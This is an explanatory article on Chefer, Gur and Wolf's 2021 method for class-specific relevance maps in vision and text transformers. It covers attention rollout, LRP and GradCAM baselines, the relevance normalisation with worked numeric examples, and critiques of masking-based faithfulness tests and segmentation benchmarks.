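# "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021)

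## Attention maps and the earlier ways of explaining a transformer

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University, was published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. It describes a method for finding which parts of an input led a transformer to assign that input to a given class. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. The method produces a heatmap over an image, or a score for each word or piece of a word in a text. Chefer and colleagues intended it for debugging and checking for bias. For example, a good heatmap should show when a classifier recognises ducks by the water around them, which may never be apparent from its accuracy.

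A transformer's attention weights already look like such a heatmap, and before 2021 most people who wanted to explain a transformer's decision displayed them. The paper argues that attention weights don't measure how much each part of the input contributed to the decision.

### How a transformer classifies

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images with almost no changes. Its Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into patches, typically of 16×16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. At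 that patch size, a 224×224-pixel image gives a 14×14 grid of patches, or 196 tokens.

ViT adds a [CLS] token, which corresponds to no patch, in front of the patch tokens. The classification head (a small final layer with one output per class) receives only this token's state after the last layer. The [CLS] token comes from BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a text model that becomes a classifier when a single output layer is added. In both models, a patch or word can therefore affect the decision only through information that reaches the [CLS] token, either directly or through other tokens.

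Tokens exchange information in the self-attention layers. From each token's vector such a layer computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned linear maps. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match, and the softmax function turns each token's row of matches into positive weights that sum to one. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V,

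$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

A is the attention map. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight of token j's value in the output for token i, and O collects these outputs. d_h is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large inputs make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which stalls training.

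Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own learned maps, and then mixes their results. ViT-Base, the version that Chefer and colleagues used, has 12 heads in each of 12 blocks, so one 224×224-pixel image produces 144 attention maps, each with 197 rows and columns. A block also contains a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The attention layer and the feed-forward network each have a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so a token keeps most of its old state and receives an update. Chefer and colleagues count the blocks backward from the output, so block 1 is the last.

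### Raw attention and attention rollout

Vaswani and colleagues suggested in passing that self-attention might make models easier to interpret, since some heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. The simplest method based on this idea is raw attention, which uses the weights in the [CLS] token's row of block 1's attention map as importance scores for the patches or words.

This leaves out every earlier block, a serious omission because by the time the input reaches block 1 of ViT-Base, each token has already drawn on the others eleven times. The vector at position 57 no longer represents patch 57 alone. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested raw attention on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with a placeholder and ranked them by how far the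 probability of the correct answer moved. They then compared this ranking with the ranking by the [CLS] token's attention. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the layer nearest the input, fell to about −0.1 in the middle layers, and recovered only to 0.29 in the last layer, the one that raw attention uses.

Their remedy was attention rollout, which traces attention back through all the layers. If a layer's attention matrix is W and its input is V, then with the skip connection the output is roughly V + WV, or (I + W)V, where I is the identity matrix. Stacking layers then amounts to multiplying such matrices. In the notation of Chefer and colleagues,

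$$\hat{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}, \qquad \mathrm{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(1)} \cdot \hat{A}^{(2)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(B)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads and B is the number of blocks. (Abnar and Zuidema halve each factor so that its rows sum to one. This rescales the final matrix and leaves the ranking of tokens alone.) Multiplying the matrices adds up all the routes by which a token could reach [CLS], each weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. On the verb task the last-layer correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.71. On a BERT-type sentiment model, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients for 100 sentences, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.13, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the model and the yardstick.

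They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square, so Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments.

The rollout formula does not include the class being explained. The network computes every $A^{(b)}$ from queries and keys, which depend on the input but not on the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout therefore gives the same map for "dog" and for "cat", and so does raw attention.

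Rollout uses the identity matrix to represent skip connections, so Mondal and Jagtap (2026) are wrong to claim in *In Transformer We Trust?* that it ignores them. The representation is crude, though, because it gives the skip path and the attention path equal weight in every block, whatever their actual sizes.

### The case against attention as explanation

Chefer and colleagues doubt that an attention map, which ignores the class, shows even what the network as a whole found important. The map comes only from queries and keys, and they call the reduction of a head to these scores "myopic". A head's output is AV, the attention weights multiplied by the values, so the values matter as much as the weights. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a large value vector may dominate. The attention map does not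 show this difference because it leaves out the values. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the step that mixes the heads.

Rollout has the same limitations and also relies on the false assumption that attention combines linearly from block to block. The attention weights in one block are a nonlinear function of what the previous blocks produced, and a nonlinear feed-forward network sits between one block's attention and the next. Chefer and colleagues observe that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens as a result.

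Rollout also cannot mark evidence against a class. The softmax gives only positive weights, and a product of matrices without negative entries has no negative entries either. Suppose one patch raises the score for "dog" and another lowers it by the same amount. If the [CLS] token draws heavily on both, rollout highlights both, even though their contributions cancel.

Mondal and Jagtap describe an earlier experiment by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace that supports the general suspicion. For several language tasks, Jain and Wallace constructed alternative attention weights that focused on quite different words but barely changed the model's prediction. This shows that a prediction does not determine the attention weights behind it. It is weaker evidence that the weights a model does produce are uninformative, because the models had not produced the alternative weights themselves.

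Chefer and colleagues also fault Abnar and Zuidema for judging rollout only against scores derived from the same network. This objection seems less persuasive than the others, because removing a word and watching how the output changes is a reasonable way to learn what the model used.

Researchers still use rollout, but make narrower claims about what it shows. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, a 2026 paper on factory image classifiers, acknowledges that rollout does not distinguish classes but still uses it because attention matrices are part of the route by which information reaches the [CLS] token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies words such as "influence" only to the rollout matrix itself and makes no claim about exactly how the network's hidden states evolve. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) similarly write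 in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that attention shows how tokens exchange information, and that which tokens mattered to the decision is a separate question.

### Methods that start from the class

Answering that further question means working backward from the score of a particular class. The best-known method of this kind in computer vision is GradCAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. GradCAM takes the last such layer and computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each feature map $F^k$, that is, how much the score would change if the map's entries changed slightly. The average gradient becomes the weight of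 that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\Big).$$

Z is the number of grid cells, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving only evidence for the class. The formula includes $y^c$, so the map depends on the class. For an image of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got one map that highlighted the cat and another that highlighted the dog.

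GradCAM leaves out everything before the layer it is applied to. Its maps are also coarse, with 14×14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, but this is a weak objection for ViT, whose patches form a grid of the same size on a 224×224-pixel image. A bigger difficulty is that a transformer lacks the last convolutional layer to which GradCAM is usually applied, so Chefer and colleagues had to choose a substitute.

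Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes all the way back. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the classifier's output, treat it as a quantity of relevance, and divide it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. The total must stay the same at every step, a requirement known as conservation. In their basic rule, a unit k with relevance $R_k$ passes to each of its inputs i the amount

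$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the input and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to k. If k has relevance 1 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. If they contribute 3 and −1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5. Positive relevance stands for evidence in favour of the class and negative relevance for evidence against it, which is the distinction that rollout cannot make.

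Conserving relevance does not guarantee a good explanation. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the result. They present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and the quality of an explanation depends on which rule is chosen.

The version that Chefer and colleagues use as a baseline counts only positive activations and positive weights, and carries relevance back to the input. Its maps should be class-specific because it starts from the chosen class, but they report that the maps for different classes are nearly identical. They note that this is common among methods that propagate all the way to the input, in which the most conspicuous regions of an image tend to obscure the signal for any one class.

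Partial LRP propagates relevance from a model's output back to a chosen layer instead of all the way to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) used it to find which attention heads matter in translation models, starting from the model's top prediction and summing the relevance within each head. A few heads in each layer received far more than the rest. As a check, Voita and colleagues pruned heads with a separate method based on learned on-off gates. Heads with identifiable functions, such as linking a verb to its subject, were pruned last, and removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. This is a good reason to distrust rollout's plain average over heads. As an explanation of a classification, though, partial LRP covers only the part of the network between the output and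 the attention map where it stops. Chefer and colleagues stop it at block 1, the block nearest the output, which leaves the same eleven blocks of ViT-Base unexamined as raw attention does.

### Three obstacles to relevance propagation in transformers

LRP carried to the input starts from a class, separates positive from negative evidence and passes through every layer, so it seems well suited to the problem. Chefer and colleagues name three features of transformers that make it hard to apply, and much of their method consists of changes to the propagation rules to handle them.

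The positive-only rule, which counts only positive activations and positive weights, suits networks in which ReLU removes negative values after each layer. ViT instead uses GELU, which lets some negative values through. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight increases the next unit's input just as two positive numbers would, but the rule discards this contribution.

A skip connection adds two sets of computed values, which may have opposite signs. If the two terms are 3 and −2.9, and their sum of 0.1 has a relevance of 1, dividing that relevance in proportion to the terms gives them scores of 30 and −29. The scores still add up to 1, so conservation holds, but each is far larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. This can happen repeatedly, because a transformer has two skip connections in every block.

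The last obstacle is the multiplication in attention. In an ordinary layer, one factor is a matrix of learned weights that stays the same for every input, so all the relevance can go to the other factor. In $QK^T$ and $AV$, the network computes both factors from the input, so both should receive relevance. If the product of 2 and 3 has relevance 1, applying the proportional rule to each factor in turn gives each factor 1, which doubles the total. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, had already pointed out that the original form of LRP did not cover product operations of this type, and extended it to one that was common in convolutional networks. Attention needs its own extension because every head in every block performs two such multiplications.

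## How the method computes a relevance map

Like rollout, Chefer and colleagues' method builds one matrix per block and multiplies the matrices across all blocks, but its matrices depend on the class. Their notes on the code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, divide the computation into three phases. The first, a relevance pass, assigns a score to every entry of every attention map. The second, a gradient pass, measures how strongly the class score responds to each entry. The third combines the scores and gradients within each block and multiplies the results across blocks.

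### Passing relevance back from the chosen class

The user picks a class t, which need not be the one the network predicted. Relevance starts at the output as a list $R^{(0)}$ with a 1 for class t and a 0 for every other class. Layers count backward from the output, so layer n receives relevance $R^{(n-1)}$ and passes $R^{(n)}$ to its own input. The general rule is

$$R_j^{(n)} = \mathcal{G}(X, Y, R^{(n-1)}) = \sum_i X_j \,\frac{\partial L_i^{(n)}(X,Y)}{\partial X_j}\,\frac{R_i^{(n-1)}}{L_i^{(n)}(X,Y)}.$$

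Here $L^{(n)}$ is the layer's operation, X is the array of numbers that receives the relevance, and Y is the other array involved, usually the learned weights. The index i runs over the layer's outputs and j over its inputs. The product of $X_j$ and the derivative estimates how much input j contributes to output i, and dividing by $L_i$ converts this to a share of the output. Input j's relevance is the sum, over all outputs, of its share multiplied by the output's relevance. In a linear layer the derivative is the weight $w_{ji}$, which gives the basic LRP rule of Bach and colleagues. Chefer and colleagues take the general form from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which splits a network's decision, layer by layer, into contributions from the layer before.

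The rule should conserve relevance:

$$\sum_j R_j^{(n)} = \sum_i R_i^{(n-1)}.$$

The rule conserves total relevance whenever the estimated contributions to each output add up to that output, as they do in a linear layer without a bias term (a learned constant added to the result). *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same rule breaks conservation in layer normalisation and softmax attention. The code avoids part of this problem. In the version that Zilliz (2022), a software company, built on the original, relevance passes unchanged through GELU, softmax and layer normalisation, so these steps preserve the total.

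For linear layers, Chefer and colleagues need a rule that copes with the negative values GELU lets through. They keep only the pairs of input and output for which activation times weight is not negative:

$$R_j^{(n)} = \sum_{i:\,(i,j)\in q} \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j':\,(i,j')\in q} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i^{(n-1)}, \qquad q = \{(i,j) : x_j w_{ji} \ge 0\}.$$

In an invented example, a unit has relevance 1 and three inputs. The activations are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the weights are 1, −1 and −1, so the contributions are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The positive-only rule assigns all the relevance to the first input. The new rule assigns 0.67 to the first input and 0.33 to the second. The third input, whose contribution is negative, receives no relevance under either rule.

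At each linear layer, the method distributes all the relevance among the inputs that supported the class and leaves out the evidence against it, so positive relevance never becomes negative there. Negative scores can arise only where the network combines two computed arrays, at the skip connections and in the matrix products of attention.

### Adding and multiplying two computed arrays

At these points Chefer and colleagues apply the general rule twice, once for each array:

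$$R^{u} = \mathcal{G}(u, v, R^{(n-1)}), \qquad R^{v} = \mathcal{G}(v, u, R^{(n-1)}).$$

According to the paper's first lemma, the rule for propagating relevance to two tensors, u and v, conserves total relevance when the network adds them, but not always when it multiplies them as matrices.

The proof for addition is short. Output j is $u_j + v_j$, and its derivative with respect to either term is 1, so

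$$R^u_j = \frac{u_j}{u_j+v_j} R_j^{(n-1)}, \qquad R^v_j = \frac{v_j}{u_j+v_j} R_j^{(n-1)}.$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so at every position the two scores add up to the relevance that arrived there.

The individual scores can still become very large, as they did for the terms 3 and −2.9 earlier. We can test the correction on an invented example with two positions. Let u = (10, 20) and v = (−9, −19), so that their sum is (1, 1), and let each output have relevance 1. The rule gives u the scores (10, 20) and v the scores (−9, −19). These add up to 30 − 28 = 2, which matches the total relevance of the outputs, but the largest score is 20 times the relevance of its output.

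For matrix multiplication the supplement to the paper writes out both sets of scores. If u has entries $u_{km}$ and v has entries $v_{ml}$, then

$$R^u_{km} = \sum_l \frac{u_{km}v_{ml}}{\sum_{m'}u_{km'}v_{m'l}}\, R^{(n-1)}_{kl}, \qquad R^v_{ml} = \sum_k \frac{u_{km}v_{ml}}{\sum_{m'}u_{km'}v_{m'l}}\, R^{(n-1)}_{kl}.$$

Now add up all the scores for u. For any one output entry (k, l), the fractions summed over m come to 1, so u receives exactly the relevance of that output. The same is true of v. Together they receive

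$$\sum_{k,m} R^u_{km} + \sum_{m,l} R^v_{ml} = 2\sum_{k,l} R^{(n-1)}_{kl}.$$

An attention head makes the error worse because it computes two products in a row. If its output has relevance 1, the plain rule assigns 1 to the values V and 1 to the attention map A, then passes A's relevance in full to both the queries and the keys. The head therefore passes back 3 units for every unit it receives, while the skip path beside it passes back only 1. Over twelve blocks, this would give attention a growing advantage solely because of how the rule counts relevance.

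### The normalisation

Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one formula. Write $S_u$ and $S_v$ for the sums of the raw scores of u and v, and S for the total relevance that arrived. The corrected scores are

$$\bar R^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u}, \qquad \bar R^v_k = R^v_k \cdot \frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_v}.$$

The first fraction sets each array's share of the total based on the size of its sum, and the second rescales the array's scores to add up to that share.

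Their second lemma states that the corrected scores conserve relevance and that the sum for each array lies between 0 and S. To prove it, add up the corrected scores for u. $S_u$ cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_j \bar R^u_j = \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\, S,$$

and v gets the complementary fraction. The two fractions add up to 1, which proves conservation. Each lies between 0 and 1, which proves the bound as long as S is positive, and the relevance pass starts from a total of 1.

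The correction works as intended for matrix multiplication. Both raw sums equal S, so it halves every score in both arrays. If the output of an attention head has a total relevance of 1, the values receive 0.5 and the queries and keys receive 0.25 each. *Vision Transformer (ViT) in PyTorch*, a copy of the method's ViT code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, skips the formula here and divides the scores of both arrays by two.

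The correction works less cleanly for skip connections, where it can turn negative scores positive. In the example above, the raw sums are 30 and −28, and S is 2. The corrected scores for u are about (0.34, 0.69), which looks reasonable. Those for v are about (0.31, 0.66), although its raw scores were negative. The array v pulled both outputs down, but the correction counts it as support for the class.

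The formula has this effect because $|S_u|/S_u$ is either 1 or −1. It multiplies both arrays by the same constant, $S/(|S_u|+|S_v|)$, and also reverses all the signs in any array with a negative sum. Using one constant for the whole array also moves relevance between positions. The two outputs each started with relevance 1, but after the correction the first position has a total of 0.66 and the second has 1.34. In a transformer, those positions may belong to different tokens.

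The lemma also bounds only the sum of each array, not its individual entries. Let u = (10, −9) and v = (−9, 10), again with an output of (1, 1) and relevance 1 at each position. The raw scores equal u and v. Each array sums to 1, S is 2, and the constant is 2/(1 + 1) = 1, so the correction leaves all four scores unchanged. The same is true at any skip connection where both sums are positive. The normalisation prevents the two arrays from having huge totals of opposite sign, but it does not prevent large scores that cancel within an array. How much this matters depends on how often real activations resemble this example, which Chefer and colleagues do not report.

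In the forward pass, each block copies a token's vector and sends one copy through the attention layer and the other around it along the skip path. In the backward pass, the code adds the relevance from the two copies before moving to the next block.

### Combining relevance with gradients

After this pass every attention map $A^{(b)}$ has a matching array of relevance scores $R^{(n_b)}$, where $n_b$ is the position of block b's softmax among the layers. Ordinary backpropagation supplies a third array of the same shape, the attention gradient $\nabla A^{(b)} = \partial y_t/\partial A^{(b)}$. Chefer and colleagues combine them into one matrix per block and multiply the matrices:

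$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(n_b)}\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\cdot \bar A^{(2)}\cdots \bar A^{(B)}.$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the superscript + replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The attention weights no longer appear in the formula, although they influence both the relevance and the gradient.

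Relevance estimates how much of the decision passed through an attention weight, while the gradient measures whether a slightly larger weight would raise or lower the class score. If a weight has high relevance but increasing it would lower the score, multiplying the two gives a negative product, which the formula drops. Rollout treats all heads equally, but in this method a head with gradients near zero adds almost nothing to the average.

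Chefer and colleagues justify dropping the negative products by saying that what remains resembles positive relevance. This is only roughly true, because two negative numbers have a positive product. A weight with relevance −0.3 and gradient −0.2 gets 0.06, the same as a weight with relevance 0.3 and gradient 0.2.

The notation also doesn't specify whether to drop negative values before or after averaging over heads. The code in the Hugging Face copy drops them first, so a negative product in one head cannot cancel a positive one in another. For example, if two heads have products of 0.6 and −0.6 for the same pair of tokens, the average is 0.3, whereas averaging first would give zero.

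The identity matrix represents the skip connections, as it does in rollout. Without it, a token's own earlier state would contribute to the product only where the token attended to itself.

A small case with invented numbers shows what the multiplication does. There are three tokens, [CLS] and two patches p1 and p2, and two blocks. In block 1, the last one, only the [CLS] row can receive anything from the gradients and relevance, because the classification head uses no other token. Let that block add (0, 0.4, 0.1) to the [CLS] row. Let block 2 add (0, 0.2, 0) to the [CLS] row and (0, 0, 0.5) to p1's row. With the identity included,

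$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&0.2&0\\ 0&1&0.5\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the [CLS] row of the result is (1, 0.6, 0.3). Patch p1 gets 0.4 from block 1 and 0.2 from block 2. Patch p2 gets only 0.1 directly. The other 0.2 is 0.4 × 0.5, the product along an indirect route: information from p2 moved into p1's vector in block 2, and from there into [CLS] in block 1. A map from block 1 alone would have rated p1 four times as highly as p2, while the full product rates it only twice as highly.

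### Where the class enters, and what the scores mean

The chosen class $t$ enters the computation through both the starting relevance $R^{(0)}$ and the gradient of $y_t$. Changing $t$ from "dog" to "cat" can therefore change both the relevance and the gradient used to compute every $\bar A^{(b)}$, even though the attention maps stay the same. Chefer and colleagues contrast their method with Contrastive-LRP and Softmax-Gradient-LRP, two earlier LRP variants that obtain a class-specific map by comparing the relevance for one class with that for all the others, a step their method doesn't need.

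The gradient is probably the main reason the maps differ between classes. Starting from the chosen class isn't enough to guarantee this, since plain LRP does the same and its maps hardly change with the class. In a linear layer, the relevance rule divides each output's relevance in the same proportions for every class, and repeated division into positive shares tends to even out the initial differences between classes. Gradients can be positive or negative at every layer, so an attention weight that raises the "dog" score and lowers the "cat" score can stay in the dog map and drop out of the cat map.

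Because the final step discards negative products, the map shows no evidence against a class. Finding the evidence for a rival class requires choosing that class and running the gradient and relevance passes again. Chefer and colleagues do this for sample film reviews, making one map for the correct sentiment and one for the opposite. They report that only their method found support for both sentiments.

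The final scores are useful for comparing patches within one map, but they do not add up to a fixed total, even if the relevance pass conserves relevance perfectly. Multiplying by the gradient rescales every entry, dropping negatives removes some of them, and adding the identity matrix adds 1 to each row's sum. The product then combines relevance from several blocks, although this is the same relevance at successive stages of one backward pass. In the three-token example, the [CLS] row sums to 1.9, and the two patches account for 0.9 of it. A score of 0.6 for p1 does not mean that p1 supplied 60 per cent of the evidence for the class.

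Even that comparison depends on the size of the gradients, since the identity matrix always contributes 1. If every number that the two blocks add in the example were ten times smaller, the patch scores would be 0.06 and 0.012, a ratio of five to one instead of two to one. This is because the indirect route's contribution shrinks a hundredfold and the direct ones only tenfold. The relevance map therefore also depends on whether $y_t$ is a probability or a raw score. Chefer and colleagues describe y as a vector of class probabilities, but the network in the Hugging Face copy outputs the classification head's raw scores, with no final softmax. The gradient of a probability becomes very small when the network is nearly certain, so using probabilities would give indirect routes less weight on those images.

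### Reading off the map

Each row of C contains scores for how much every token influences one particular token. The classifier uses the [CLS] token to make its prediction, so Chefer and colleagues keep only the [CLS] row. They remove the entries for [CLS] itself and for any other special tokens, such as the separators that BERT places between pieces of text.

For ViT-Base this leaves 196 scores, which the method arranges in the 14×14 grid of the patches and enlarges to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. The heatmap appears to follow an object's outline, but it contains no detail finer than a patch. The relevance pass could continue to the pixels, as it does in the LRP baseline, but this method uses only the scores it collects at the attention maps.

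Software may rescale a relevance map before displaying it as a heatmap. Zilliz's *transformer_visualization* module (2022), for example, rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Every map then has a bright spot, including the map for a class to which the network assigns a very low probability. The heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" can show that the two classes draw on different parts of a picture, but their brightness does not show which class has more support.

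For text, the remaining scores don't have to be arranged in a grid or enlarged, because each one already belongs to a word or part of a word. Scores for parts of words can be hard to interpret. In one film review, BERT's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and Chefer and colleagues found that the two halves supported opposite sentiments.

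## Tests by masking the input and by comparison with human annotations

A relevance map is only useful if it highlights the patches or words that the network used. Nobody has a list of these for a trained network, so Chefer and colleagues test the maps indirectly in two ways. First, they mask parts of the input and measure how the network's accuracy changes, which tests faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the network used. Second, they compare the maps with object outlines and text passages marked by people, which tests plausibility, or how well a map agrees with what people consider the right evidence. Their method came first in every comparison they report, by margins from about one point to more than thirty.

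### Masking an image in order of relevance

The masking test uses ViT-Base and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, Chefer and colleagues rank the pixels by relevance and mask a growing share of them. At each step they record top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the network gives the correct class the highest score. In positive perturbation they mask the most relevant pixels first, and accuracy should fall quickly if the relevance map is good. In negative perturbation they mask the least relevant pixels first, and accuracy should stay high. The score is the area under the accuracy curve between 10 and 90 per cent masking.

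Chefer, Gur and Wolf ran each test twice, once with maps for the class the network predicted and once with maps for the image's true class. Rollout and raw attention have no separate scores for the true class because they produce the same map whatever the class.

| Method | Positive, predicted class (lower is better) | Positive, true class | Negative, predicted class (higher is better) | Negative, true class |
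|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | – | 53.1 | – |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | – | 45.55 | – |
| GradCAM | 34.06 | 33.56 | 41.52 | 42.02 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 41.93 | 43.49 | 43.49 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 | 50.49 | 50.49 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 16.04 | 54.16 | 55.04 |

Chefer and colleagues describe their method's margin as large in both tests. That is fair for GradCAM and LRP, but on the negative test the method leads rollout by only about one point. Rollout, which ignores the class, is therefore almost as good at finding patches that the network can do without.

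If a map ranked pixels at random, masking from the top or from the bottom of the ranking would give about the same score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) therefore uses the gap between the two scores as a measure of faithfulness. For the predicted class, the gap is 37.1 points for Chefer and colleagues' method, 33.1 for rollout, 30.9 for partial LRP, 21.6 for raw attention, 7.5 for GradCAM and 1.6 for LRP carried back to the input, which ranked pixels hardly better than chance.

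The new method's scores each improve by about one point when its maps are made for the true class instead of the predicted class. The two classes differ only on images that the network misclassifies, so the whole improvement comes from those images. On such an image, a map for the true class picks out pixels that favour the correct answer, and masking the others can turn a wrong prediction into a right one. Partial LRP's scores are the same to two decimal places for both classes, which supports the claim that its maps barely depend on the class.

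### What a drop in accuracy can show

A photograph with half its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training set, so the network may fail on it for that reason rather than because the mask removed important evidence. The choice of what replaces the masked pixels also affects the result, but Chefer and colleagues neither specify their choice nor compare alternatives.

In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images, replacing masked pixels with the mean colour, black, random values or a blurred copy of the image. They used deletion, which removes the most relevant pixels first, and insertion, which starts from a fully masked image and restores the most relevant pixels first. Both tests track the network's score for the class instead of its accuracy. On ViT-Base, the method's deletion score was 0.44 with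 the blurred copy and between 0.13 and 0.15 with the other three replacements.

Changing the fill also changed the ranking of methods, even though the maps were the same. With the mean colour as the fill, insertion minus deletion was 0.28 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 0.11 for Integrated Gradients, an older method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With blur, the figures were 0.17 and 0.38.

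In one example, a photograph of a bird, Integrated Gradients did better on deletion by removing scattered pixels. The class score dropped quickly, although the bird was still easy to recognise. The map isn't necessarily wrong, since the network may be sensitive to those pixels, but sensitivity to scattered blank pixels is weak evidence of how the network handles an ordinary photograph. Chefer and colleagues' maps are smooth, so masking based on them removes connected regions, and this problem probably affects them less.

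More recent studies confirm that the choice of fill affects the results of masking tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine fills on a ViT, using 6,000 explanations, and found deletion too dependent on the fill to be reliable and insertion only slightly more stable. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With a black fill, a random ranking had a deletion score of 0.355 and the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test could hardly distinguish any of them from chance. When they blocked the patches inside the attention computation, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. However, their classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, on 116 test samples, and they did not include Chefer and colleagues' method. Chefer and colleagues' masking test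 did not fail this badly, since its positive scores range from 17 to 42.

Other measures of faithfulness have problems too. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that different measures often rank methods differently, and that a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing measures. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that one common measure, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found that existing measures are poor at distinguishing advanced methods from random scores. It proposes a measure that compares pairs of pixel groups. By this measure, attention-based explanations improve when they use gradients and when they combine several layers. Chefer and colleagues' method does both,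 which gives its design some indirect support.

Researchers still use masking, but with more precautions. *Learn to Rank* averages positive and negative perturbation over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation because the results depend on which kind is used. The positive and negative tests can also disagree. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes a method that beat its baseline by about four points on average in the negative test but did slightly worse than the baseline in half of the positive tests. Chefer and colleagues' method led on both tests, which is therefore better evidence for it than either result alone.

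### Object outlines and film reviews

For the comparison with human annotations, Chefer and colleagues used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images from 445 categories with the objects outlined. They counted each pixel with a score above its map's mean as part of the object. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labeled as object or background. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averages the results. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the scores themselves, so it needs no threshold.

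| Method | Pixel accuracy (%) | mAP (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| GradCAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

The method scores 6.5 points higher than rollout on mIoU but only 1.3 points higher on mAP. mAP depends on how a map ranks the pixels, while pixel accuracy and mIoU also depend on the map's mean, which is used as the threshold. Part of the larger lead on mIoU may therefore come from the choice of threshold.

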